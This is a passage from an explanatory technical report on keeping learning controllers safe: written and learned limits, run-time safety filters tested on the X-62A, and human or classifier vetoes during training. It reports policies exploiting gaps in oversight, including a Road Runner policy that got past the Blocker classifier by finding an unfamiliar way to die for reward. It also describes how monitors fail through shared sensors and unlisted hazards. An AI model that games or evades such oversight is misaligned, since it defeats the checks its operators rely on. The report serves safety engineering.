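Whether a manoeuvre is unexpected depends on what the other pilot knows. A turn that alarms the pilot on one flight can be routine on the next, after a briefing, even if the positions and speeds are identical. An operator therefore cannot use limits on position or speed to distinguish the two. Forcing the lead to change course is just as hard to define, because the lead might have turned anyway. The operator can only limit something measurable that usually accompanies the problem, such as the closing speed, or prescribe the manoeuvres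 in advance.

Substitutes of this kind lose some of the original meaning. The soft constraint on smooth flight is supposed to discourage abrupt turns and climbs towards the lead, but its formula uses only the aircraft's relative horizontal speed, so it misses climbs. The 500-foot condition in the position constraints also uses only horizontal distance, so a wingman 3,000 feet below the lead and 200 feet to one side counts as close. That might only waste some reward in training, but in a hard limit it would block a harmless flight path.

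Rules with exceptions are also difficult to write down. Hobbs and colleagues note that losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can be safe in some circumstances, and they require the pilot to end the test if it lasts "too long". To turn this into a rule a machine can apply, the operator has to specify the number of seconds and list the circumstances. Each exception makes the rule fit the pilots' judgement better, but it also gives a policy in training another loophole to exploit.

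### Learning limits from people

If people can recognise safe behaviour better than they can describe it, an algorithm might infer the limits from what they do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid ground where it would roll over. An experienced driver stays off such ground, though few engineers could write a formula for it.

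Inverse constraint learning starts with expert demonstrations and a reward for the task. An algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible and compares the states it visits with those that the expert visits. If the policy earns extra reward through a shortcut that the expert never takes, the algorithm infers that something about the shortcut is forbidden and adds it to the constraint. It then trains a new policy under the updated constraint and repeats the comparison.

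Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the algorithm recovers every state from which breaking the expert's limit is inevitable, rather than the limit itself. For a driver among trees, it recovers the set of states from which a collision is inevitable, which is larger than the area the trees occupy. An expert who never hits a tree never enters a state that must end in hitting one, so the demonstrations look the same whichever set the expert was trying to avoid.

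The inferred set is useful because everything outside it is the largest safe set, which engineers struggle to compute. But that safe set applies only to the expert's machine. Suppose an algorithm watches pilots of the aircraft that accelerates upwards at 15 m/s², and learns to allow 120 m to stop a descent at 60 m/s, ignoring delay. An aircraft that manages only 10 m/s² needs 180 m, so under the learned limit it could drop 60 m below the floor. If the floor itself were written down, an engineer would recalculate the stopping distance for the second aircraft.

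Other methods learn from people's choices between examples of behaviour. *Safe RLHF*, which *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) reviews, learns a reward and a constraint together, but people must judge performance and safety separately. A pilot who prefers one flight to another may be thinking of safety, comfort and speed at once, so an operator who turned that preference into a limit might forbid flights that were merely uncomfortable.

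The main objection to learned limits is that they inherit the gaps in the data. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that lowers the estimated value of states unlike those in the demonstrations. In four simulated tasks, the method produced fewer safety violations than two methods that infer constraints explicitly, although it gave up some reward in tasks that involved a lot of interaction. The researchers acknowledge that it can be too cautious or not cautious enough where demonstrations are sparse.

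This is a serious weakness for a learning controller, because training can lead it to states that no person has demonstrated. A method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe would probably have rejected Swift's tight but harmless line through the descending half-loop, while one that treats them as safe could allow a head-on pass.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that infers constraints from demonstrations and chooses the start and goal of the next one according to what it has yet to learn. In simulations and hardware experiments, it inferred the constraints more accurately than an algorithm that chose at random. Another demonstration is easy to get with a robot arm, but with an aircraft, the most informative one may require someone to fly close to the limit.

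*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison between a learned boundary and a written one. The study simulated a pilot pushing the rudder one way and then the other in aircraft with uncertain properties. A flight became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to raise the alarm a quarter of a second earlier. The monitor predicted the aircraft's state that far ahead and compared the prediction with safe and unsafe examples. A simpler version that only checked the predicted acceleration against the known limit separated safe flights from unsafe ones better.

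Feldman and colleagues suggest their method for cases where no such formula is available, and the comparison is weaker in those cases. Their monitor also has a statistical guarantee that lets an operator set the largest acceptable share of unsafe flights it misses. With the 50 unsafe examples they used, that share cannot be set below one in 51, or about 2 percent, unless the alarm sounds all the time. The guarantee also depends on the real aircraft resembling those in the simulator.

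An operator does best to write down every limit that has a usable formula and to learn only what is left. Learned limits are better suited to soft constraints, where a mistake distorts the training reward, than to hard ones, where a mistake can let the aircraft crash.

### Who may change a limit

In Have Leash, the ground station, the lead pilot and the wingman's crew can each stop the test. The wingman's safety pilot has the final say on safety and should always have the lead in sight, whereas the lead pilot may not always see the wingman. The safety trips can also disconnect the policy and the filter automatically.

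Relaxing a limit is more dangerous than stopping a test, but the crew sometimes has to do it in flight. The safety pilot or the test engineer can adjust the filter, switch it off, or redraw the geofence as conditions on the range change. Hobbs and colleagues require software to check a new boundary before it reaches the filter, and the change takes effect only while the safety pilot is flying. They also require the interface to warn the crew before they switch the filter back on if the aircraft is already too close to the lead aircraft or outside the geofence.

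One person's decision may be enough for a geofence on a single test flight. For a limit that applies to a whole fleet, it would be sensible to let anyone stop a flight but require a second person's approval to relax the limit, because relaxing it wrongly can destroy an aircraft, while a needless stop wastes a test.

Needless stops also add risk. Hobbs and colleagues count failure to achieve the purpose of a flight as an accident because the crew may have to fly again and face the same risks. If overly tight limits end one test in five early, the team needs 25 percent more attempts to complete the same number of tests. Sensor noise causes more needless stops when an aircraft is near a limit, because a false reading can trigger a safety trip.

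Tight limits also reduce the airspace the aircraft can use. Singletary and colleagues found that their filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which they list as a limitation of the design. The floor and ceiling in their altitude test were 4,000 feet (about 1,219 m) apart. An operator who assumed that the aircraft in the earlier example could pull up at only 5 m/s² would reserve 390 m for a 60 m/s descent, including the delay. That is almost a third of the band, compared with an eighth at the true value of 15 m/s².

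## Filters that check each command before it reaches the machine

A run-time filter passes, changes or replaces each nominal command before it reaches the machine. It is needed because written limits do not by themselves stop a policy from issuing a dangerous command. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and they used it to protect human pilots before anyone applied it to a learning controller.

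### Monitor, decision rule and backup

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their introduction to run-time assurance with this incident.

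Auto GCAS has the three parts that most filters share. A monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a terrain map plus a buffer. A decision rule starts the recovery when the path meets the terrain. The backup controller then flies the recovery, which on the F-16 is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Engineers use the term Simplex architecture for a filter that switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one.

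For a controller that issues commands at fixed intervals, a Simplex filter can start with a safe set that the backup controller can keep the machine inside.

1. Predict the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the nominal command for one time step.
2. If that state is in the safe set, pass the command.
3. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command instead.

A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. The filter passes a command only if its check shows that the next state is safe, and otherwise the backup controller keeps the machine inside the set. For example, the aircraft descending at 60 m/s needs 150 m to stop, including the delay. At 50 commands a second, it descends 1.2 m per command. If it is 151 m above the floor and the policy's next command is to keep descending, the next state would be 149.8 m above the floor, which is too low to stop in time.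 The filter blocks that command and the backup controller pulls up from 151 m, which is enough room to stop.

This argument doesn't depend on how the nominal controller works. Engineers can verify a small filter instead of a network with thousands of weights, and they don't have to repeat the work when the operator installs a new policy. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller behind the filter. A policy that constantly triggers the filter keeps the machine at the edge of the safe set, where any mistake in the filter matters most.

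In the second step, the filter must tell whether a state is safe. Engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance and store it. This makes the check fast, but the computation is often impossible for a complex machine. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. The state is safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a level circle at a safe altitude. Auto GCAS simulates its recovery in flight.

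### When to step in and when to let go

A filter that pulls the aircraft up too early is a nuisance, and a pilot may switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

In a 1995 study of how late a recovery could start, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would scrape the ground. They used these times to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and treated any automatic recovery that began with less time than that left as free of nuisance. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

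The filter also needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched switching filter returns it as soon as the nominal command is safe again. If the policy keeps commanding a dive, the filter may reject one command, accept the next and reject the one after that. This rapid alternation, known as chatter, wears out the machine's moving parts and makes the ride rough. One remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it.

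A latched filter keeps control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other latched systems stay engaged until a person assesses the problem and resets them. This suits a learning controller that has just done something nobody understands, but the backup must be able to fly safely until the reset.

A correcting filter avoids the abrupt switch by changing the nominal command only as much as necessary. Hobbs and colleagues chose this kind of filter for the wingman in Have Leash, the hypothetical formation flight, because they wanted smooth corrections that still let the policy perform its task.

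### The nearest permitted command

To correct a command, the filter has to predict how that command will affect the safety margin. Most correcting filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it.

The altitude floor shows how this works. Let $z$ be the height above the floor, $v$ the descent rate and $u$ the upward acceleration that the controller commands, with a maximum of $a = 15$ m/s². Ignoring the delay for now, the aircraft obeys

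$$\dot z = -v, \qquad \dot v = -u$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The obvious choice for the barrier function is the height $z$, but its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain $u$. The filter could not use it to judge the present command. Subtracting the height needed to stop solves this problem for a descending aircraft:

$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \dot h = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,u$$

The filter then requires every command to satisfy the barrier condition

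$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. A margin that starts at $h(0)$ is therefore at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ after $t$ seconds, which never falls below zero.

Substituting $\dot h$ into the condition gives the smallest upward acceleration that the filter allows:

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

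At 60 m/s the aircraft needs 120 m to stop, so at 140 m above the floor its margin is 20 m. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, it must accelerate upwards at 10 m/s² or more. The filter passes a policy command of 12 m/s² unchanged but raises a command of zero to 10 m/s². With no margin left, the minimum is the full 15 m/s².

$\gamma$ determines when the filter acts. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it starts to interfere with a steady 60 m/s descent when the margin is 120 m. With $\gamma = 3$, it does not interfere until the margin is 20 m, and then has to pull much harder over a short distance.

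A real aircraft has several limits and more than one command. The filter finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$ by solving

$$\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(x,u) \ge -\gamma_i h_i(x) \ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the machine and $U$ contains the commands it can carry out. This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance and, for the vehicle models that engineers normally use, each condition is linear in $u$. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly, and this one has only two unknowns if the aircraft takes two commands, such as roll rate and load factor.

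The hard part is finding a suitable $h$ beforehand. At every point in the safe set, at least one command in $U$ must satisfy the condition. The formula for the floor meets this requirement because the full 15 m/s² always satisfies the condition. For an aircraft with eight variables and several limits, there may be no suitable formula that anyone can write down.

### Predicting the path and allowing for uncertainty

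A predictive filter avoids this difficulty by planning a way to reach safety each time it checks a command. It searches for a sequence of commands that breaks no limit and takes the machine to a small set of states known to be safe, with the first command as close as possible to the nominal one. It sends only the first command of the sequence and then plans again. If the search fails or takes too long, the machine can follow the rest of the last successful plan.

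Hobbs and colleagues simulated a filter with this kind of search for a small spacecraft that had to stay half a kilometre from another one. The escape had to end in an orbit that would keep the spacecraft clear without any further thrust. The freedom to plan requires more computing, because with two commands and a ten-second plan at ten steps per second, the filter has to choose 200 numbers instead of two.

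Looking only one step ahead takes much less computation. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used such a filter in simulation on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policies chose both the command and the time until the next one, and the filter predicted the machine's tilt when the next command was due. If the predicted tilt exceeded a threshold, a conventional feedback controller took over and issued commands at the shortest interval. The threshold was below the tilt at which this backup would run out of control power. In a dive, predicting a single short step would not be enough unless the filter compared the predicted state with a proper safe set, as in the Simplex example.

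The researchers checked that their backup would not drive simplified models of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-dimensional quadcopter further from balance. The same check failed for a three-dimensional quadcopter, but the policy still flew it successfully and the filter never had to intervene. This is evidence that the policy was good, but not that the filter would have saved the quadcopter from a worse policy.

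A filter based on reachable sets calculates every state that could arise within stated bounds, so it doesn't rely on a single predicted path being accurate. Suppose a robot arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and a person's hand moves at up to 2 m/s. If the sensor is 0.05 seconds late and accurate to 1 cm, the hand could be up to 51 cm from its measured position when the arm comes to rest. The filter lets the arm continue only if it can stop without touching that region.

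Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter of this type for robot arms and ran its checks 1,000 times a second. It slows or stops the arm along the path the policy chose. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policies completed 91 percent of attempts on a standard controller with no filter, about 70 percent with the braking filter, and 4 percent with a barrier-function filter.

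According to Römer and colleagues, the barrier-function filter did so badly because it pushed the arm off its path into positions that were absent from the policy's training. A filter can therefore keep a machine safe but make it fail at its task. The researchers were testing their own design against a rival, and their policies had learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement. But policies trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness in unfamiliar states. The researchers' remedy suits a robot arm better than an aeroplane, because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

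Reachable sets can be slow to compute exactly, so engineers often enclose them in simpler shapes. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, for some models, one simulation with twice the usual number of variables gives a box that contains every possible outcome. Because the box is larger than the true set, the filter blocks some safe commands.

The methods differ mainly in how much work engineers do beforehand and how much the filter does in flight:

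| Filter | Model and preparation | Computation for each command |
|---|---|---|
| Switching with a stored safe set | A model for one step, a backup controller and a safe set | Predict one step and look up the result |
| Switching with a simulated backup | A model for the whole recovery, a backup controller and a small safe set for it to end in | Simulate one recovery |
| Barrier function | A formula for a control-invariant set and a model of how commands change it | Solve a small quadratic program |
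| Predictive | A model for the whole plan and a small safe set for it to end in | Search over a sequence of commands |
| Reachable sets | Bounds on disturbances, delays and sensor errors, and a safe way to stop or escape | Calculate a range of possible futures |

### Backup sets and blending in Guardrails

Guardrails, the filter that flew on the X-62A, simulates a backup manoeuvre as Auto GCAS does but takes control gradually. Singletary and colleagues give it a backup set, a small set of states where the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The filter simulates the backup for $T$ seconds from the present state $x$ and records the smallest margin it finds:

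$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}$$

In this formula, $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit, and $h_b$ is the margin by which the aircraft ends up inside the backup set. When $h_I$ is not negative, the backup would work if it began now. Singletary and colleagues show that the states passing this test form a control-invariant set, so engineers don't have to find a formula for one in advance.

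The filter then mixes the nominal command with the backup command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{nom}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The backup's share, $\lambda$, is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches one when no margin remains. The designer chooses $\beta$, which sets how suddenly the share rises.

Suppose the aircraft in the earlier example is 170 m above the floor and needs 150 m to stop descending. A simulated pull-up would bottom out with a margin of 20 m above the floor. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre, then $\lambda = e^{-0.05 \times 20} = e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the policy commands a steady descent and the backup commands 15 m/s² upwards, the aircraft receives a command of about 5.5 m/s² upwards. The next table compares this filter with the earlier barrier-function filter, using $\gamma = 1$ and the same descent rate and margins.

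| Margin | Backup's share $\lambda$ | Blended command | Barrier-function command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.01 | 0.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0.05 | 0.7 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0.37 | 5.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 0 m | 1 | 15 m/s² | 15 m/s² |

Blending also changes commands that are already safe. If the policy commanded 12 m/s² at a margin of 20 m, the barrier-function filter would leave the command unchanged, but the blend would raise it to 13.1 m/s². Blending can even combine two good manoeuvres into a bad one. If the policy turns right to avoid a geofence and the backup turns left, an equal blend would send the aircraft straight ahead. In theory the aircraft still stays safe, because the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero, but it comes closer to the fence than it would with either turn alone.

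Singletary and colleagues accept such imperfections in return for simpler computation. The blend requires only the simulated path of the backup, while a barrier-function filter built on a simulated backup must also calculate how a small change in the current state would alter that whole path. For a model with eight variables, this adds 64 quantities to track alongside the original eight.

### The X-62A flights

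Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. They completed 14 test points, which are planned trials under set conditions, over five flights. In each trial a human pilot flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to break its limits. No learned policy was in control on these flights.

The backup manoeuvre carried the aircraft away from a geofence in a level turn of up to 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. To enforce the g-limits, the filter instead cut off any load-factor command outside the permitted range.

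In the g-limit test, the range was 0.2 to 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more than 4 g. This test produced the overshoots of fractions of a g mentioned earlier.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, pushed against the ceiling for a while, then did the same at the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and the pilot always kept some control because $\lambda$ remained below one. When the pilot pointed the aircraft away from a limit, the filter quickly returned control.

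The filter also let the aircraft bob up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. Singletary and colleagues attribute this oscillation to fluctuations in $\lambda$. A simple calculation shows how these can arise. Suppose the pilot commands 5 m/s² downwards and the backup commands 5 m/s² upwards. With $\beta$ at 0.05 per metre, the two commands cancel when the margin is about 14 m. The aircraft accelerates downwards when the margin is larger and upwards when it is smaller. An aircraft that responds late will overshoot this balance point in both directions.

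Giving the backup a larger share of control near the limit, or making its manoeuvre more forceful, would reduce the oscillation. The team decided against both because it wanted the pilot to keep enough control there. That reason would be weaker if a learned policy were flying, since an operator has less cause to preserve a policy's control near the limit than a pilot's.

In the geofence test, the filter had to coordinate roll and load factor. As the aircraft flew straight at the fence, the filter banked it until it flew alongside. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the filter had almost complete control and kept the aircraft parallel to it.

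Later trials tested limits in combination. In one, the pilot approached a geofence in a shallow dive so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the altitude floor together. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor. Two more trials added the 4 g limit. In the first, the filter turned the aircraft away from the fence, then stopped a second attempt from the other side. The second lasted ten minutes and included several attempts. The altitude and geofence limits held throughout, but the measured g-load again slightly exceeded its limit.

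Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The claim is fair for altitude and position, but the g-limit result depends on accepting small violations. Andrew Singletary, the first author, co-founded and heads 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. The article includes graphs of the overshoots and the oscillation, which help readers judge the result independently.

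The flights are good evidence that a filter can run on a full-size jet and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform with a learning controller. In principle the filter works the same way whatever the source of the nominal command, but a policy may produce jerkier commands than a pilot and bring the aircraft to the limit in attitudes that nobody tried. A few pilots on five flights could not test everything a policy might find in millions of simulated flights.

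### Errors in the model and delays

A filter's guarantee applies to its model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a point, leaves out wind and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of flight. Singletary and colleagues answer that filters with even simpler models have worked on drones and walking robots. That is encouraging, although a jet near its limits may behave in unexpected ways that a drone does not.

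The stronger reply is to put bounds on the error and make the filter safe for every case within them. Suppose engineers know only that the aircraft can accelerate upwards at 13 to 15 m/s² and takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to respond. In the worst case, an aircraft descending at 60 m/s travels 42 m before it responds and another 138 m before it stops. The total is 180 m instead of 150 m, so the aircraft loses 30 m of usable airspace. A robust barrier function makes the same allowance by requiring its condition to hold for every disturbance in a given range, but the guarantee still fails if a gust exceeds that range. Engineers could instead add detail to the model, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex model is sometimes less accurate.

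The filter can also add delay, because it needs time to check the nominal command. The Have Leash design assumes that the policy delivers each command early enough for this check. To allow for delay, engineers can have the filter predict the state when its command will take effect, and give it a stored escape to use if a calculation runs late. This works for delays up to the longest they have planned for.

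### When the policy and the filter fail together

A policy and a filter that run as separate software can still fail together if they rely on the same sensor. Suppose the aircraft needs 150 m to avoid breaking the floor, and both systems read an altimeter that shows 170 m above the floor when the true height is 120 m. The policy continues its descent because it appears to have room. The filter calculates a margin of 20 m and leaves the policy with 63 percent of the control, although the aircraft can no longer avoid breaking the floor.

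Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can undo most of the benefit of having two components. Suppose the policy issues a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and the filter independently fails to stop one such command in 1,000. A violation then occurs about once in a million flights. If a sensor that both use also fails dangerously once in 10,000 flights, the violation rate rises about 100-fold, however good the filter's logic is.

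If engineers build the filter from the equations in the training simulator, an error in those equations may give an unsafe manoeuvre a high reward in training and also cause the filter to allow it. Training makes this more likely than chance alone would, because it favours manoeuvres that the simulator overrates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about learned models that predict the results of actions. When one system both chooses and evaluates actions, its shared data and internal representations can cause both functions to fail together.

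The remedy is to give the filter its own sensors and, where possible, an independently tested model. Monitors can also check that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. Auto GCAS needs such checks because a faulty navigation system could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It stays inactive if a system it depends on fails.

Deactivating a faulty filter is sensible when an alert pilot is flying. If a learned policy is flying, deactivating the filter would leave the policy unsupervised, so a fault in the filter should also end the policy's control. In Have Leash, the safety pilot and the aircraft's safety trips provide further protection, but the trips help against a bad sensor only if they don't rely on that sensor too.

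### Limits that conflict and hazards that nobody listed

Two limits may each be reasonable but together leave no safe command. At 75 degrees of bank, which the X-62A reached in one of the combined trials, a level turn takes about 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves only about 0.35 m/s² of upward acceleration to stop a descent. Stopping a 20 m/s descent would then take nearly 580 m of altitude. Rolling out of the turn would shorten that distance but might take the aircraft through the geofence.

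Guardrails deals with this by testing one backup manoeuvre against all the limits together. If the simulated turn respects the altitude floor, the geofence and the g-limit, the aircraft has a way out. The filter has to act while that turn is still possible within all three limits, so it may intervene well before any single limit would require it.

Other systems use a separate monitor and backup for each limit and then rank them. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. It may leave the permitted area to avoid hitting the ground, which is usually right, but not if the neighbouring airspace is full of other aircraft. Separate modules are easier to verify and replace, while a combined design can find better solutions but needs more resources. In either case, the operator should set the priorities before the flight. A barrier-function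 filter also needs a backup for when its quadratic program has no solution.

A filter also doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody has encoded. On some of the Guardrails flights the aircraft rapidly lost speed, a known danger in hard manoeuvring because an aircraft that flies too slowly can stall. The filter had no speed limit to enforce, and its model did not calculate how speed would change. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

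Engineers can make such additions whenever they discover a hazard, and methods such as STPA help them find some hazards before the first flight. They also have to list situations in which the filter's own response would be dangerous. For example, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could harm both aircraft. A policy that has found a new way of flying can bring the machine into situations that are on neither list, and the filter will pass its commands as long as the listed margins are sufficient.

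## Blocking unsafe actions during training

Early in training, a learning controller tries many actions that a fully trained one would not. On a real machine, a person or a filter has to block the most dangerous of these. Blocking protects the machine, but because the blocked actions never take effect, it also changes what the policy learns about danger.

### A human veto and the classifier that replaced it

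In 2017 Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error*, tried to train policies to play Atari video games without a single catastrophic mistake. Games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic. Their method had five steps:

1. The policy proposes an action. A person looks at it together with the current frame of the game, which runs slowly enough for a decision.
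2. If the action is acceptable, the game carries it out. If it is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action, and the policy receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
3. The computer stores the frame, the proposed action and the person's verdict.
4. After 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to reproduce the verdicts.
5. The Blocker takes over from the person, the game runs at full speed, and the policy trains for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never switches off.

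The Blocker fails if it misses even one catastrophe, but blocking a harmless action only slows learning. The researchers therefore suggest making it block any action that seems even slightly likely to cause a catastrophe, then relaxing it until the policy can learn the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
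| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, policies caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker was a large improvement even in Road Runner, but an early version had failed there almost completely. Policies trained on this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment makes them repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. The early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker presumably let this through because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting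 wrong labels among the 20,000 stored frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

A learned blocker is tested harder than most classifiers because training will tend to steer the agent towards any unsafe action that the blocker misses and that leads to reward. The blocker has fewer such gaps when the catastrophe is simple. In Pong, the Blocker stopped even a policy that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

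Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty exceeded anything the policy could earn in a game, yet the policy never completely stopped causing catastrophes because it kept forgetting how to avoid them. Once a policy avoids a danger, it no longer gathers experience of it, and further training can undo what it learned. Even after a policy had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting forbidden actions when the researchers ended the learning and made it always take its most probable action. Blocking therefore has to continue for as long as the policy is learning.

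### The human labour, then and now

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time $C$ with a simple product:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one action, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of actions the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, these values were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 actions per example, which multiply to about 4.4 hours.

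Collecting examples takes longer as the policy improves. After 200,000 frames the Pong policy had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With a policy that good from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers assumed that a policy might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge and estimated that the work would take a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous watching. Swift, the racing drone, also trained for 100 million steps.

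In 2017, Saunders and colleagues considered human oversight the only way to avoid every accident in a complex real-world task, but engineers now have other sources of vetoes. The 2017 paper suggested seeking out catastrophes deliberately so that the Blocker's early training data would include many of them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for four-legged robots in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In simulation, they trained an adversary to drive a robot into falls and collisions while a second policy learned to prevent them. They built a filter from the result without a person labelling any actions.

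Researchers have also reduced how much people need to watch, with some methods requesting help only when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for real robots in which a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. This intervention agent keeps learning alongside the policy, while a person remains as a safety backstop. However, someone still has to recognise and label any danger that engineers can neither simulate nor write as a formula.

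### Learning from a person who takes the controls

A policy can learn what to avoid from a veto, but when a person takes over, it can also learn what to do instead. Several methods train on both the rejected actions and the person's corrections.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a driving policy this way, first in a simulator with 20 road scenarios and then on a real uncrewed ground vehicle. In the simulator, a person watched the screen and could take over at any time with a steering wheel. The designers wrote no reward formula. Whenever the person overrode the policy, the algorithm gave the person's action a value of +1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1. It estimated all other values from what happened next:

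$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In this formula, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out a bonus for varied behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action has a value of about −0.90 if it leads to a rejected action ten steps later, and about −0.37 if the rejected action comes 100 steps later. The policy can therefore learn to change course well before the point where the person had to step in.

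Li and colleagues report that the vehicle learned to drive in the real world within a practical training time. The approach's weakness is that the values depend entirely on the supervisor. A needless takeover affects them as much as one that prevents a crash, and a danger the supervisor fails to notice has no effect on them.

Methods differ in how much they rely on the person's correction. An algorithm that imitates the correction assumes that the person drove well after taking over. RLIF, a method reviewed in *UniIntervene++*, instead assigns a negative reward to the start of each takeover and uses reinforcement learning to find a better action. The correction can then be clumsy, as long as the person had good reason to step in.

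Both approaches are vulnerable to late takeovers. If a driver travelling at 20 metres per second brakes one second too late, the record contains 20 metres of bad driving that nobody rejected. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses this problem for self-driving cars by copying the recorded correction and moving it earlier in half-second steps, which produces several possible trajectories for training. It also adds alternative trajectories planned by the driving model, in case the takeover was unnecessary or an earlier correction would not fit the situation. These additions are educated guesses, because nobody drove the earlier corrections and no one can be sure how other traffic would have responded.

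*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) measured how much data human takeovers can save. Four participants taught a simulated quadcopter to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform. They either flew every training episode themselves or flew the first half and supervised the second, holding down a joystick trigger to take over. The network updated during the flight, so participants could soon see the effect of a correction. For the same amount of human interaction, the mixed method gave better landings and needed 32 percent less data on average.

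The likely reason is that takeovers happen where the policy is weak, whereas a full demonstration mostly repeats what the policy can already do. The exact saving is uncertain because there were only four people and at most 20 episodes in each condition. The policy also learned by imitation, not from a reward, so it had less opportunity than a reinforcement-learning controller to discover a manoeuvre that no participant would have flown.

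### How a shield works out what to permit

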